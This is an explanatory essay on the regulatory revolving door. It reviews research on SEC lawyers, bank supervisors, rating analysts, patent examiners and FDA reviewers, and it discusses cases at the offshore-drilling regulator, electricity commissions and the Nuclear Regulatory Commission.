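Suppose an official at a financial regulator earns $180,000 a year and could earn $900,000 in the industry, $720,000 more. If being tough on companies raises the official's chance of an industry job offer by ten percentage points, toughness adds $72,000 a year to expected pay, or 40 percent of the official's current salary. If toughness lowers the chance by ten points, expected pay falls by the same amount. The pay gap makes the incentive strong, but whether it encourages toughness or leniency depends on which one employers value.

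Employers may reward officials who go easy on them. Economists call this "quid pro quo" or "rent seeking". In Chicago Booth's *Should We Stop the Revolving Door?*, Thomas Wollmann, an economist who has studied patent examiners, doubts that companies call new examiners to promise them jobs. He thinks examiners gradually learn to consider their career hopes. Employers may also want former officials for their contacts. An official who expects this will spend more time getting to know senior colleagues and less time on cases.

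Other employers may want skill, which gives officials a reason to be tough. A bank facing an investigation needs someone who knows how investigations work, and officials can show that they do by winning hard cases. Economists call this the "human capital" hypothesis. In Yeon-Koo Che's 1995 model, the best officials are the most likely to leave, but the regulator still gains from letting them go, because the prospect of an outside job makes officials work harder beforehand.

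Officials may also favour complicated rules, since people who understand them can charge more for their knowledge. If the official in the example has an even chance of moving to the industry, and a new rule that few outsiders understand would raise the salary there from $900,000 to $1 million, the rule is worth an expected $50,000 a year to the official. This "regulatory schooling" idea also predicts that regulators will be strict, but the strictness may cost companies and their customers money without making anyone safer. Zheng's *The revolving door* proposes a similar "market expansion" theory, in which officials gain from rules that increase demand for the services they will later sell.

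One official can face several of these incentives at once. Suppose a heavy fine on a bank raises the official's chance of an offer from other employers by four points but lowers the chance of an offer from that bank by ten. The net loss is six points, worth $43,200 a year to the official. If the bank was never going to make an offer, the official instead gains $28,800 a year from the same fine. An official who thought only about money would be strict with most banks and lenient with the one that looked likely to hire them.

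### Trial lawyers at the SEC

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) polices share trading and company accounts. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) traced the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil lawsuits over false accounts between 1990 and 2007. By mid-2011, 31 percent of the lawyers had left for private law firms, some of which defend companies the SEC sues. The study compared their cases with those of the other lawyers, most of whom were still at the SEC.

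The study judged toughness by how much money the SEC collected, whether the case also went to criminal prosecutors, and whether the SEC charged the chief executive. An SEC lawyer looking for a job might avoid charging a chief executive because doing so makes an enemy of someone influential.

Lawyers who later joined private firms won more money in cases that involved damages, and did not differ on the other two measures. The gap was clearer for those who joined firms that regularly defend clients against the SEC. These recruits were the toughest, whereas they should have been the most lenient if favours got people hired. For each extra case in the sample that the future employer had defended, damages were 28 percent higher. Criminal proceedings and a charge against the chief executive were each about 7 percent more likely.

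The best lawyers may win more and also get better job offers. deHaan and colleagues adjusted for law school and experience, and their result also held when they accounted for how likely each lawyer was to leave. If ability does explain the gap, the study doesn't show that the prospect of a job made anyone work harder, but it would still count against the idea that the lawyers who left had been lenient.

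A bigger problem is that the study covers only cases that the SEC took to court. Most of the lawyers in it seem to have worked in the trial unit, which takes over once the SEC has decided to sue. The easiest favour is to drop an inquiry before that. In 2001 the SEC dropped an inquiry into Deutsche Bank, and a few months later the SEC's enforcement director, Richard Walker, took a job at the bank, according to Chicago Booth. Nobody has proved a link, and a study of court cases could not detect one. Michael Smallberg of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, did not dispute the study's findings, but he told The New York Times that his group had found contacts between current and former SEC staff long before cases reached litigation.

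deHaan and colleagues tried to get round this by looking at cases with heavy press coverage, which a lawyer could hardly drop. Someone who wanted to do a favour in such a case would have to do it through milder charges or penalties. Outcomes in these cases were no different.

The study found some signs of leniency. Among lawyers who went on to firms specialising in SEC cases, enforcement was weaker on some measures for those based in Washington, close to the SEC's leaders, and for those whose new firm employed many former SEC staff. This pattern is plausible because contacts would be most valuable to these lawyers. But the study ran six tests of this kind on several measures, so a couple of results like this could be chance.

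If law firms only want skill, it is also hard to explain why almost nobody moves from the SEC to the firms that sue companies on behalf of shareholders. According to an article in ProMarket, the work needs similar skills, and one leading firm of this kind earns at least as much per lawyer as the big defence firms. Perhaps defence firms are paying for contacts inside the SEC, or for knowledge of how its staff decide which cases to pursue. Neither would require the lawyer to have been lenient in office.

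The evidence on people who come to regulators from industry is mixed. In a smaller sample, deHaan and colleagues found no difference between SEC lawyers who had come from private firms and those who had not. Research described in Texas McCombs' *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?* found that regulators favoured former employers, though the favouritism faded over time. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, regard the research on SEC staff as inconclusive and worry more about the heads of its divisions, who may bring the private sector's outlook with them. This is close to what Kwak calls cultural capture, and comparing trial lawyers would not reveal it.

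### Bank supervisors

Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, collected the CVs of about 34,000 current and former staff of US banking regulators from a professional networking site. They reasoned that if leniency helped officials get private-sector jobs, fewer should leave for those jobs while their regulator was enforcing the rules strictly. Instead, between 1988 and 2013, slightly more people left in the states and years with more of the most severe enforcement orders. More people also joined the regulators in those states and years, an effect about six times as large.

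Lucca and colleagues think this fits the schooling idea, in which people join a regulator to learn the rules and leave to sell the knowledge. I think the evidence is weak for any of the theories. The CVs do not show what each person did in office, so those who left may have been the most lenient. Banks in trouble receive more orders and need more people who understand them, so they might hire more former officials regardless of how those officials had behaved. Lucca and colleagues also had no direct measure of how complicated the rules were, and they call their test "admittedly naïve".

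Banks could also weaken supervision through hiring, even if no official goes easy on them. Amit Seru, one of the three economists, told Chicago Booth that banks might be hiring away the most capable regulators, who make life difficult for them. He added that companies also want good people and that there is nothing wrong with that.

The CVs are better evidence of how hard it is to keep staff. About 88 percent of the people who joined a banking regulator in 1988 stayed for at least three years, but only 64 percent of those who joined two decades later did. People with a law degree, a master's or a doctorate stayed about two years less than their colleagues, a large gap given that the median stay was six years.

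*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) compares state and federal examiners' decisions about the same banks. Under a 1994 law, the two take turns inspecting many American banks every 12 or 18 months, on a schedule that doesn't depend on the bank's condition. They rate each bank from 1 (sound) to 5. Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did. The state examiners' leniency may have done harm, since banks with a larger gap between their federal and state ratings were more likely to end up in severe difficulty.

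The gap was narrower in states where many state examiners went on to work in finance, the opposite of what we would expect if they were lenient because they hoped for jobs. Local unemployment had the largest effect, with a rise of one standard deviation widening the gap by about half. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that state examiners care more about the local economy, and so go easier on banks when jobs and lending are at risk. State examiners were less lenient in states that spent more of their budget on training, and more lenient with larger banks, which pay larger fees towards state supervision. In this study, pressure from the local economy and from fees looks like a greater threat to independence than the revolving door.

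The test of the revolving door is rough, though. Agarwal and colleagues also treat moves into finance as a sign that a state's examiners are good, and good examiners could be so strict overall that a few favours would not show up in the average. Federal examiners leave for banks too, and comparing state examiners with them cannot detect leniency that both groups share.

In a more recent study of senior federal officials, Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang also found that those who move between government and business are stricter. They issue more enforcement actions than other officials and oversee more rules and more complex ones. The researchers' explanation is that ambitious officials build up competence and a reputation before moving on. But the schooling idea also predicts complex rules, so strict officials may be creating demand for their own services. The rules may also lead to the job moves,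 if the most heavily regulated industries need the most former regulators.

### What companies gain from hiring a regulator

Shive and Forster (2017), in *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, studied executives and directors of financial firms from 2001 to 2015, including many who had worked for the Federal Reserve, the SEC or other financial regulators. When a firm announced that it was hiring a former regulator, its shares rose by an average of 0.6 percent compared with the rest of its industry, or 0.8 percent if the person was joining the board or becoming one of the top three executives. Changes among the top three that did not involve a former regulator brought no such gain on average.

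The price rise could mean that shareholders expected either favours from the regulator or better management. But the firms also became safer. In the quarter after the hire, the company-specific part of their share-price swings fell by about 7.5 percent of its average. They also borrowed less relative to their size and were more likely to have a chief risk officer. These changes were mostly larger when the recruit came from an agency that monitors banks' risks, and were absent when the recruit's old agency did not regulate the firm. Shive and Forster conclude that firms often hire former regulators because they need to reduce their risks, perhaps at the regulator's request.

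Shive and Forster found little sign of fewer enforcement actions or lower fines in the two years before and after a hire. But their data include only public actions, and supervisors often handle a bank's problems through unpublished informal agreements. Shive and Forster therefore conclude only that any favours are not flagrant.

These hires are common. Shive and Forster found that 31 percent of 994 listed financial firms had a director or senior executive who had worked for a financial regulator, according to the 2024 study *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*. *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025), by Asaf Eckstein, Ziv Granov and Ariel Shillo, reports that 495 of the 6,430 directors and executives at America's 500 largest listed companies had worked in government, in any role. These 495 people were spread across 298 of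 the companies. Over a third of them had made the move within two years, and only 128 had joined a company in the sector they had worked on in government.

Of the 495, only 13 had come from the SEC, compared with 65 from the Federal Reserve. But the count leaves out law firms, where many SEC lawyers go, so it doesn't show that few people leave the SEC for the private sector. Eckstein, Granov and Shillo recommend different rules for different agencies and jobs, which seems sensible, but their figures show where officials went, not how they had behaved in office.

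### Credit-rating analysts

Rating agencies are private companies that judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. Their analysts are not regulators, but like regulators, they judge companies that might later hire them. Researchers can also compare a rating with what later happened to the debt, whereas it is hard to tell whether an SEC fine was the right size.

Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016), in *Revolving doors on Wall Street*, studied credit analysts who left for companies they had rated. These analysts inflated their future employers' ratings by an average of 0.18 to 0.23 notches, which is like raising about one rating in five by one step on the rating scale. They did not inflate the ratings of other companies they covered. An earlier version, which deHaan and colleagues summarise, found that these analysts tended to be tough until their last year at the agency.

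Kempf (2019), in *The Job Rating Game*, reached a more favourable view of the revolving door. The study covers 24,406 ratings that 245 analysts at the rating agency Moody's gave to securities built from pools of loans and issued between 2000 and 2009. A separate team at Moody's later corrects ratings, so Kempf could measure how wrong each analyst's first rating had been. Later, 27 percent of the analysts joined a prestigious investment bank that sold such securities. Analysts who were one standard deviation more accurate than colleagues rating similar products at the same time were 78 percent more likely to get such a job.

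Kempf then tested whether the prospect of a bank job made analysts work harder, by following the same analysts as their chances of getting one changed. These chances rose when investment banks were hiring more, and when colleagues who had started in the same year but rated other products were leaving for banks. A rise of one standard deviation in the chance of a bank job went with ratings 38 to 44 percent more accurate. The second test is less convincing than the first, because colleagues who leave together may have friends and ambitions in common.

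Kempf's method compares analysts within Moody's, so it would miss the effect if hopes of a bank job made all of them more lenient. This limit matters for these years because Moody's later had to downgrade a large share of the mortgage securities it had rated highly before the financial crisis. An analyst could have been more accurate than their colleagues and still far too generous.

Kempf did find favours to individual banks. Analysts who were generous overall were no more likely to get a job at a bank, but those who were generous about one bank's deals were more likely to get a job there. According to ProMarket's account of an earlier version of the research, analysts' ratings of their future employers' securities became less accurate in their last year at Moody's, much as Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia found. Kempf's overall result is more positive because most of an analyst's ratings concern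 companies that will never hire them. Kempf told Chicago Booth that there were few examples of analysts rating a soon-to-be employer, and that the benefits may outweigh the harms.

The same kind of favouritism appears among the analysts who advise investors on which shares to buy. Ben Lourie of the University of California, Irvine, found that these analysts gave a company more favourable forecasts and recommendations in the year before they joined it, and even downgraded its competitors. Lourie told Chicago Booth that this need not be deliberate. A company interviewing an analyst already knows the analyst's opinion of it, and is unlikely to hire someone who thinks badly of it.

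### Patent examiners

*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) analyses more than a million patent decisions by the US Patent and Trademark Office, many of them made by examiners who later left for private practice. The office assigns applications more or less at random to examiners within a specialist group, so examiners cannot easily choose applications from a company they favour.

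This allows a comparison that the SEC data do not. Tabakovic and Wollmann could check whether examiners were more generous to the firms that later hired them than to other firms, and whether colleagues were equally generous to the same firms. A generous examiner would also approve more applications from other firms, and a firm with better inventions would also get more approvals from other examiners. After allowing for both, they found that examiners granted 12.6 to 17.6 percent more patents to their later employers. The ordinary rate seems to be about 67 or 68 approvals per 100 applications, so the later employers got about 76 to 79.

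Examiners might like a firm's work and join it for that reason, with no thought of a reward. Tabakovic and Wollmann therefore also looked at firms that might have hired an examiner but did not. They guessed where examiners would like to live based on the location of their colleges, and found that examiners were more generous to firms near those places.

Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Ryan Israelsen offer a more innocent explanation for a similar pattern. They found that rating analysts gave higher ratings to bonds issued in their home states. The generous analysts had moved away, while those who still lived there were harsher. Kimberly Cornaggia thinks people who leave a place remember the happy things about it. Patent examiners might feel the same about their college towns.

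Tabakovic and Wollmann report in their National Bureau of Economic Research abstract that examiners were most lenient in years when firms were actively hiring, and that the effects were weaker in recessions. Fond memories do not explain this timing, because they should not depend on the job market. The favoured patents also claimed broader rights and received fewer citations from later patents, a common sign of lower quality. These results are the best evidence in this literature that the hope of a job can change official decisions.

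Tabakovic and Wollmann argue, in the Cato Institute version of their paper, that law firms can have reason to hire examiners who let weak applications through, because an examiner can grant a patent and still show skill in the written reasons for doing so. Law firms also value experience at the patent office for its own sake. The public would get worse patents even if the firms never intended to reward leniency.

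### Why the results differ

Studies that find departing regulators are tougher mostly compare them with colleagues who stay, across all their work. Studies that find favours look at decisions about the future employer. Both can be right, because an official can be strict with most banks and lenient with the one they later join. If the lenient decisions are rare, a study of averages can miss them.

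The kind of employer also matters. A company applying for a patent wants the examiner to grant it, and a borrower wants a high credit rating. But a law firm that defends companies against the SEC doesn't need the SEC to be lenient, because its clients pay more when the SEC is tough. So the finding that SEC lawyers are aggressive before joining such firms is poor evidence of how an official would treat a bank that might offer them a job directly.

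Wollmann has suggested that it matters whether an overseer is private or public. A rating agency could go out of business if its ratings became worthless, while a government office faces no such pressure. But this doesn't explain the results very well, since Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia found favours at private agencies and deHaan and colleagues found toughness at a public one.

It probably matters more whether outsiders can see good work. Later corrections expose a careless rating, and a win in court is public, so an ambitious analyst or lawyer has a reason to do good work. A weak patent may go unnoticed for years unless someone challenges it, and almost nobody hears about an investigation that an official quietly drops. Researchers depend on the same public records, so they know most about the decisions where officials have the strongest reasons to do their jobs well.

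Finally, favours seem to cluster near the end of an official's time in office, so averaging over a whole career dilutes them. Lucca and colleagues cite a 1986 study of the Federal Communications Commission by the political scientist Jeffrey Cohen, which found that members who later worked in the industry voted more in its favour in their final year. The economist Ernesto Dal Bó has warned that such effects are hard to separate from the commissioners' party loyalties. When deHaan and colleagues looked at lawyers' last year at the SEC, they did not report the same softening.

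Kempf argues that a ban on joining any bank would remove much of analysts' reason to do accurate work, and that a narrower ban on joining companies they had recently rated would do less harm. The narrower ban would cover fewer moves, since 27 percent of the analysts in Kempf's data joined a prestigious bank that sold securities rated by Moody's, but only 13 percent joined one whose deals they had rated themselves.

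## What happened at energy and drug regulators?

Investigators and journalists have looked more closely at individual officials at energy and drug regulators than at financial regulators. They found that inspectors of offshore oil platforms took gifts from the companies they inspected, and that many drug reviewers later worked for drug companies. But they could seldom connect a gift or a job to a particular bad decision. The best-known safety failure, the Deepwater Horizon disaster, owed more to weak rules and untrained staff. Since 2025, the White House has also put unusually strong pressure on the US nuclear and drug regulators.

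### Gifts at the offshore-drilling regulator

From 1982 until 2010 the Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the US Interior Department, both policed offshore drilling and collected the government's income from it, so any delay for safety also delayed revenue. By 2008 it was collecting more than $8 billion a year from oil, gas and other minerals. The presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon disaster later wrote that the agency had "a built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling", as Safety+Health's *Blame to go around* reports.

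Some oil companies paid the government in oil, which a small MMS office in Colorado then sold. The Interior Department Office of Inspector General's *Investigative Report of MMS Oil Marketing Group* (2008) drew on interviews with staff and company representatives and on thousands of emails. It found that 19 employees, about a third of the office, had accepted gifts from oil and gas companies between 2002 and 2006. Two of them did so on at least 135 occasions. The nine employees whom the investigators examined most closely received gifts worth less than $7,000 in total. Two employees had sexual relationships with company representatives and did not recuse themselves from work involving those companies.

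The staff said they had to socialise with the companies to learn about the market, and one said that the office's goal was to be "part of industry". But one company representative said that people rarely discussed business at these events, and others said that Energy Department officials routinely declined the meals they were offered. The office sold oil and did not inspect platforms, so its conduct is only indirect evidence about safety.

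The Interior Department Office of Inspector General's *Island Operating Company, et. al* (2010) is about safety inspectors at the MMS office in Lake Charles, Louisiana. Several accepted lunches and free entry to shooting contests and fishing tournaments. Two flew to Atlanta on a private plane for a college football game with a friend who worked for an oil and gas production company. One of the two told an oil company employee by email that he accepted gifts from "good friends that I wouldn't write up anyway".

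The district manager, Larry Williamson, told investigators, "Obviously, we're all oil industry." Almost all his inspectors had worked for oil companies on the platforms they inspected, and some had known the companies' staff since childhood. This is close to what Kwak calls cultural capture. The acting inspector general, Mary Kendall, wrote that she was most concerned about how easily these inspectors moved between industry and government.

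One inspector had worked for Island Operating Company, which ran platforms for their owners, before he joined the MMS. In June 2008 he began discussing a return to the company, and he kept inspecting its platforms until he left to join it in August. He should have stood aside. He reported no violations in four inspections after the talks began, compared with 16 in 47 inspections over the previous autumn, winter and spring. The drop looks like a favour to a future employer, but it could also be chance. At most 16 of the 47 earlier inspections found a violation, so an inspector who had not changed his habits would have had a probability of about one in five, or better, of reporting none in four inspections. Federal prosecutors declined the case.

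The inspector general's best evidence that gifts affected an official's conduct concerns Don Howard, a regional supervisor in New Orleans. Between 2004 and 2006 Howard accepted hunting and fishing trips and other gifts worth about $6,678 from Rowan, a drilling contractor. After a hurricane sank one of Rowan's rigs, he improperly issued a letter, apparently at the company's request, directing it to salvage the rig. The letter seemed to be an important part of Rowan's attempt to collect $90 million in insurance. The MMS dismissed Howard in January 2007, and he later pleaded guilty to leaving gifts off his disclosure form. He got a year's probation and a $3,000 fine.

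After Howard's dismissal, the gifts mostly stopped. Federal rules had long limited gifts from companies to $20 at a time, and staff had ethics training every year, so the dismissal seems to be what changed their behaviour.

### The Deepwater Horizon disaster

The Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling a well for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, exploded on April 20, 2010, killing eleven people and spilling more than four million barrels of oil. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, which President Barack Obama set up to investigate, traced the immediate causes to mistakes by BP and its contractors Halliburton and Transocean. It called the failure of industry management the "clear root cause". The Union of Concerned Scientists' *BP and Other Companies Exploited a Regulatory Agency* (2017) mainly criticizes the regulator, but it also quotes this finding.

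The commission (2011) also criticised the MMS. The agency did not require a negative-pressure test, which shows whether a sealed well is leaking. Misreading such a test contributed greatly to the blowout. Four days before the explosion, BP asked to set a cement plug 3,300 feet below the seabed, when the rules normally allowed no more than 1,000 feet. An MMS official spoke to BP and approved the request in less than 90 minutes. The rules allowed exceptions if they were at least as safe as the standard method, but it is not clear what the official did to check this.

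The commission attributed this approval to inadequate rules, training and guidance, and did not suggest that he had received a gift or wanted a job. He seems to have relied on the company for a judgment he was not equipped to make. An experienced colleague might have helped him, but a ban on gifts or a cooling-off period would not have. One of the commission's chairs, a former senator, said the regulators were "consistently outmatched", according to ENR's *Oil-Spill Panel Seeks Industry, Federal Actions*.

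Politicians were partly responsible. The commission wrote that industry, members of Congress and several administrations had resisted or failed to support stricter rules and better funding. *Reform in Real Time*, by the political scientist Christopher Carrigan, describes the political and social pressure for more drilling. In a chapter of Carpenter and Moss's book, he argues that the MMS was mostly doing what elected politicians and the public wanted by leasing more of the seabed and bringing in money. If so, making the agency more independent of industry would not have been enough, because the politicians overseeing it wanted the same thing as the companies.

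Interior Secretary Ken Salazar announced within a month of the explosion that he would split the MMS, and by late 2011 separate offices handled leasing, safety and revenue. The commission's chairs thought this did not go far enough. The safety and leasing offices still reported to the same senior official at the department, who now faced the conflict between safety and production.

### Electing the regulators of electricity

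In most American states the governor appoints the commissioners who set electricity prices, and in about ten states voters elect them. Besley and Coate (2003), in *Elected Versus Appointed Regulators*, argue that this choice affects whose side the commissioners take.

Suppose a voter wants cheaper electricity but cares much more about schools and taxes. A governor with popular views on schools can appoint commissioners who favor the power company and still win this vote. The company and its shareholders care about the appointment, so the governor gains their support and loses little. If voters elect the commissioners directly, electricity is the only issue in that race, and a candidate who sides with the power company has little else to offer them.

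Besley and Coate compared 40 states that kept the same system for choosing regulators from 1960 to 1997, adjusting for each state's costs and population. Households paid significantly less in states that elected their regulators. Besley puts the difference at about $60 per household a year in 1992 prices (roughly $140 today). According to Hauge's *Oust the Louse*, elected regulators also let companies pass on less of any cost increase, though earlier studies had found no consistent pattern.

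States that elect their regulators may differ from other states in ways the study did not measure. The sample left out states that changed systems, so it could not show what happened to prices when a state switched. Lower prices can also lead a company to put off maintenance or new power stations if it cannot recover its expenses.

Elections do not keep companies out of the choice of regulator, either. In 2019 the parent company of Arizona's largest electricity supplier disclosed that it had given about $10.7 million to political groups in 2014, when two seats on the state's commission were up for election. But voters can react strongly to their bills. In November 2025, after a series of price rises, Georgians voted out two Republican commissioners by wide margins. Elections suit electricity regulation because every household sees its bill each month, whereas hardly any voter can tell whether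 a reactor inspector or a drug reviewer has done good work.

### Staff losses at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

The NRC had about 2,800 staff at the start of 2025, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a non-profit that promotes nuclear energy. In May 2026 Bradley Crowell, a Democratic commissioner, told senators that the agency had lost 510 employees in 16 months and hired only 59, as Bloomberg Government's *US Nuclear Regulators Show Concern Over Staffing Impacts on Work* (2026) reported. That is a net loss of about 16 percent of its staff.

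ProPublica reported in March 2026 that staff losses at the NRC were especially heavy in the teams for reactor and materials safety, and among people with at least ten years at the agency. The NRC hired nearly 350 people in the last year of Joe Biden's presidency and fewer than 60 in the first year of Donald Trump's second term.

In May 2025, Trump ordered the agency to reduce its workforce. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found a net loss of about 500 staff between July 2024 and June 2026, mostly through voluntary retirement. Political pressure could still be a cause, because people may choose to retire when their job becomes unpleasant.

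The NRC also made little use of its powers to recruit and keep people. A 2024 law, the ADVANCE Act, let it hire experts directly, pay them more and award bonuses. By July 2026, according to GAO's *Nuclear Power*, the agency had given $335,000 in performance bonuses to 18 people and had not used the other two powers. Officials said they first had to finish a reorganisation and a workforce-planning tool, which was running late. Being able to pay more may therefore do little for an agency whose leaders are not trying to expand it.

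Supporters of the changes think a smaller NRC can do more. One senator predicted in an opening statement to the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee (2026) that recent reforms would let the agency complete its licensing work faster and with fewer staff. An agency official also said that artificial intelligence was shortening licensing reviews (Graham, 2026, *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*). Software may well speed up paperwork, but the agency still needs engineers who can tell when the software is wrong, and many of its most experienced people have left.

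### Who directs the nuclear regulator?

Some of the political pressure on the NRC is on the public record. Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson from the commission and, in January 2026, replaced its chair. According to *How the NRC lost its independence* (Camacho 2026), the White House now reviews all of the agency's draft rules. Presidents have always been able to choose the chair, but ProPublica reports that the review of draft rules is new for the NRC.

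Other evidence comes from leaks. In May 2025 a representative of DOGE, Elon Musk's government cost-cutting team, met the NRC's chair and senior staff. Three people with knowledge of the meeting said the representative expected the agency to approve reactors that the Energy or Defense Departments had already tested (Camacho and Behr 2025, *DOGE told regulator to ‘rubber stamp’ nuclear*). ProPublica obtained records of a later meeting at which Seth Cohen, a lawyer who had entered government through DOGE, told Energy Department officials to assume that the NRC would "do whatever we tell the NRC to do". Three current officials told E&E News that the NRC made major decisions only with the consent of the White House or the Energy Department.

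The officials are anonymous, and Cohen may have been boasting. But the accounts come from separate meetings and different reporters, and they are consistent with the public changes. Republican commissioner Annie Caputo's resignation in July 2025 is weaker evidence, because she said she wanted to focus on her family (Axios, 2025).

Ho Nieh, whom Trump made NRC chair in January 2026, denies that the administration has compromised the agency. In April, Nieh told members of Congress that it was not under attack (Portuondo 2026, *‘Not under attack’*). In June, Nieh said that the NRC agreed with the administration about speeding up licensing but was not sacrificing safety, and that "independence does not mean isolation" (Acharya 2026, *‘Independence does not mean isolation’*). Nieh has a reasonable point, because Congress also wanted faster licensing and passed the ADVANCE Act with support from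 both parties. An elected government may decide that the country needs more reactors, but it is a different matter for officials outside the agency to decide whether a particular design is safe.

The White House has also given companies a way to influence the regulator. ProPublica found that leaders of nuclear companies saw drafts of Trump's 2025 executive orders on nuclear power and could suggest changes. Cohen handed out hats from Valar Atomics, a reactor start-up, at the NRC's offices, and the agency's ethics officials warned him that this probably broke the rules.

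It is too early to know whether safety has suffered. In May 2026 one critic told the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee that some of the turbulence had subsided now that all five commissioners were in place. The public evidence so far concerns pressure and proposed rules more than unsafe licences. Early drafts would have cut the time for inspecting emergency preparations by 56 percent, according to ProPublica, and in September the NRC proposed a broad rewrite of its reactor rules (Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs*). GAO (2026) found that the NRC had not carried out any of the nine priority recommendations GAO had identified in May 2025, some of which concern having enough knowledgeable staff to review licences.

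### Where drug reviewers go

The FDA employs doctors to examine the trial data that companies submit with a new drug. In a 2016 paper in the medical journal BMJ, Vinay Prasad and Jeffrey Bien used public sources such as LinkedIn to trace the careers of 55 reviewers who had worked on cancer and blood drugs between 2001 and 2010. Of the 26 who had left the FDA, 15 (about 58 percent) went on to work or consult for the drug industry. Those 15 made up 27 percent of all the reviewers in the study.

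Prasad worried that reviewers who expect to work for the industry may regulate differently, but the study did not look at their decisions. Cancer specialists who know how to test drugs unsurprisingly find work at companies that make them. Most of their other job options are in hospitals and universities, which also run trials that companies pay for.

A 2018 investigation by Charles Piller in Science identified 16 FDA medical examiners who had worked on 28 drug approvals and then left for other jobs. Eleven of them were working for or advising companies they had recently regulated. This is more worrying than a move elsewhere in the industry, because studies of rating analysts and patent examiners found favouritism towards future employers in particular. But all 28 drugs won approval, so these cases can't show whether reviewers who rejected a company's drug were less likely to get a job there.

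Officials in more senior posts also often move to industry. In a 2023 article in *Health Affairs*, Genevieve Kanter and Daniel Carpenter studied political appointees at the Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the FDA, from 2004 to 2020. They found that 15 percent had come directly from private industry and 32 percent went directly to it. Like Prasad and Bien, they measured job moves and did not test whether the appointees had favoured anyone.

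### The reviewer of OxyContin

Curtis Wright led the FDA's medical review of OxyContin, a slow-release opioid painkiller made by Purdue Pharma, which the agency approved in December 1995. The label said the drug's delayed absorption was believed to reduce the risk of abuse. Purdue had no clinical study showing this, but its sales staff used the claim to reassure doctors. Users soon found they could crush the tablets and get the whole dose at once. The FDA removed the claim in 2001, and in 2007 Purdue pleaded guilty to misleading doctors and patients about the drug's risks.

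Wright left the FDA in 1997 and, after a short time at another company, joined Purdue in 1998. Patrick Radden Keefe reports in *Empire of Pain* (2021) that Wright's first-year pay package at Purdue was worth nearly $400,000. In a confidential 2006 Justice Department memo that Keefe describes, prosecutors wrote that Purdue employees had rented a room near Wright's FDA office and spent days helping him with his reviews of the drug.

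No one has shown that Wright and Purdue discussed a job before the approval, though people often describe the case as a simple exchange of an approval for a job. He joined the company more than two years after the approval, and other FDA officials also had to sign off on the drug. In his review, Wright wrote that OxyContin had no significant advantage over existing painkillers beyond less frequent doses, and that the company's promotion of it should be limited. Prosecutors never charged him.

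Purdue's help with the review is more troubling than Wright's later job. If the memo is accurate, Purdue helped write the FDA's assessment of Purdue's own product, which would have been improper even if Wright had stayed at the agency until he retired. A rule about later jobs would not have prevented this, but a rule requiring officials to record every contact with a company might have.

### Advisers with financial ties

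For Science's 2018 investigation, Piller also examined payments to 107 doctors who had sat on the FDA's advisory panels for the same 28 drugs. Over nearly four years, 40 of them received more than $10,000 in payments or research support after the votes, from the drugs' makers or competitors. Of these, 26 received more than $100,000 and six more than $1 million. The FDA checks advisers for conflicts of interest before a meeting, but it does not track what they receive afterwards.

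Much of this money paid for research at the advisers' hospitals, and leading specialists would attract such funding anyway. Payments from competitors are also hard to interpret as rewards for voting yes. To find out whether financial ties correlate with votes, researchers need to compare advisers with and without them.

In a 2014 Milbank Quarterly paper, Genevieve Pham-Kanter, who now publishes as Kanter, studied the votes of nearly 1,400 members of FDA drug committees between 1997 and 2011. On average, a member had a 52 percent chance of voting for the company whose drug was under review. The chance was 63 percent for members with a financial interest in that company alone, and 84 percent for those who sat on an advisory board for that company alone. Members with ties to several competing companies showed no such tendency.

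The study suggests that loyalty to one company matters. If experts with industry ties were simply more enthusiastic about new drugs, those with the most ties should have been the most favourable, and they were not. But companies also choose their advisers, and they probably invite doctors who already think well of their products, which may partly explain the 84 percent figure.

It is less clear that members with conflicts of interest change the result. In a 2006 JAMA article, Peter Lurie and colleagues studied 221 FDA committee meetings from 2001 to 2004. At least one member disclosed a conflict at 73 percent of them. Excluding members with conflicts would have made the votes less favourable to the drug in most cases, but would not have changed the majority at any meeting.

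Audrey Zhang, Jason Schwartz and Joseph Ross found in 2019 that the FDA disagreed with 22 percent of its advisory panels' recommendations between 2008 and 2015. In about three-quarters of these cases, the FDA was stricter than the panel. This is evidence against the idea that the agency's career reviewers, many of whom later work in the industry, are generally lenient toward it.

### Why reviewers might stay strict

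Carpenter's explanation is that FDA officials care a great deal about their reputation. In *Reputation and Power* (2010) he argues that the agency's power over drug companies depends on doctors, scientists and the public believing that it protects patients. Frances Kelsey became a national hero for refusing to approve thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in other countries. A reviewer who approves a dangerous drug risks public disgrace, while patients who suffer from a delay seldom know that the drug would have helped them.

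A reputation for rigour may also help reviewers find jobs, as it seems to help the SEC's trial lawyers. Drug companies need people who know what a demanding reviewer will ask.

Carpenter's 2004 article *Protection without Capture* also shows how a regulator could treat large companies better without serving their interests. An agency that has reviewed many drugs from one company knows how reliable its data are, so it can reasonably decide faster on that company's drugs than on a newcomer's. Someone who saw only the approval times might take this for favouritism. The job moves don't prove favouritism either, because a reviewer can join a company whose drug deserved approval.

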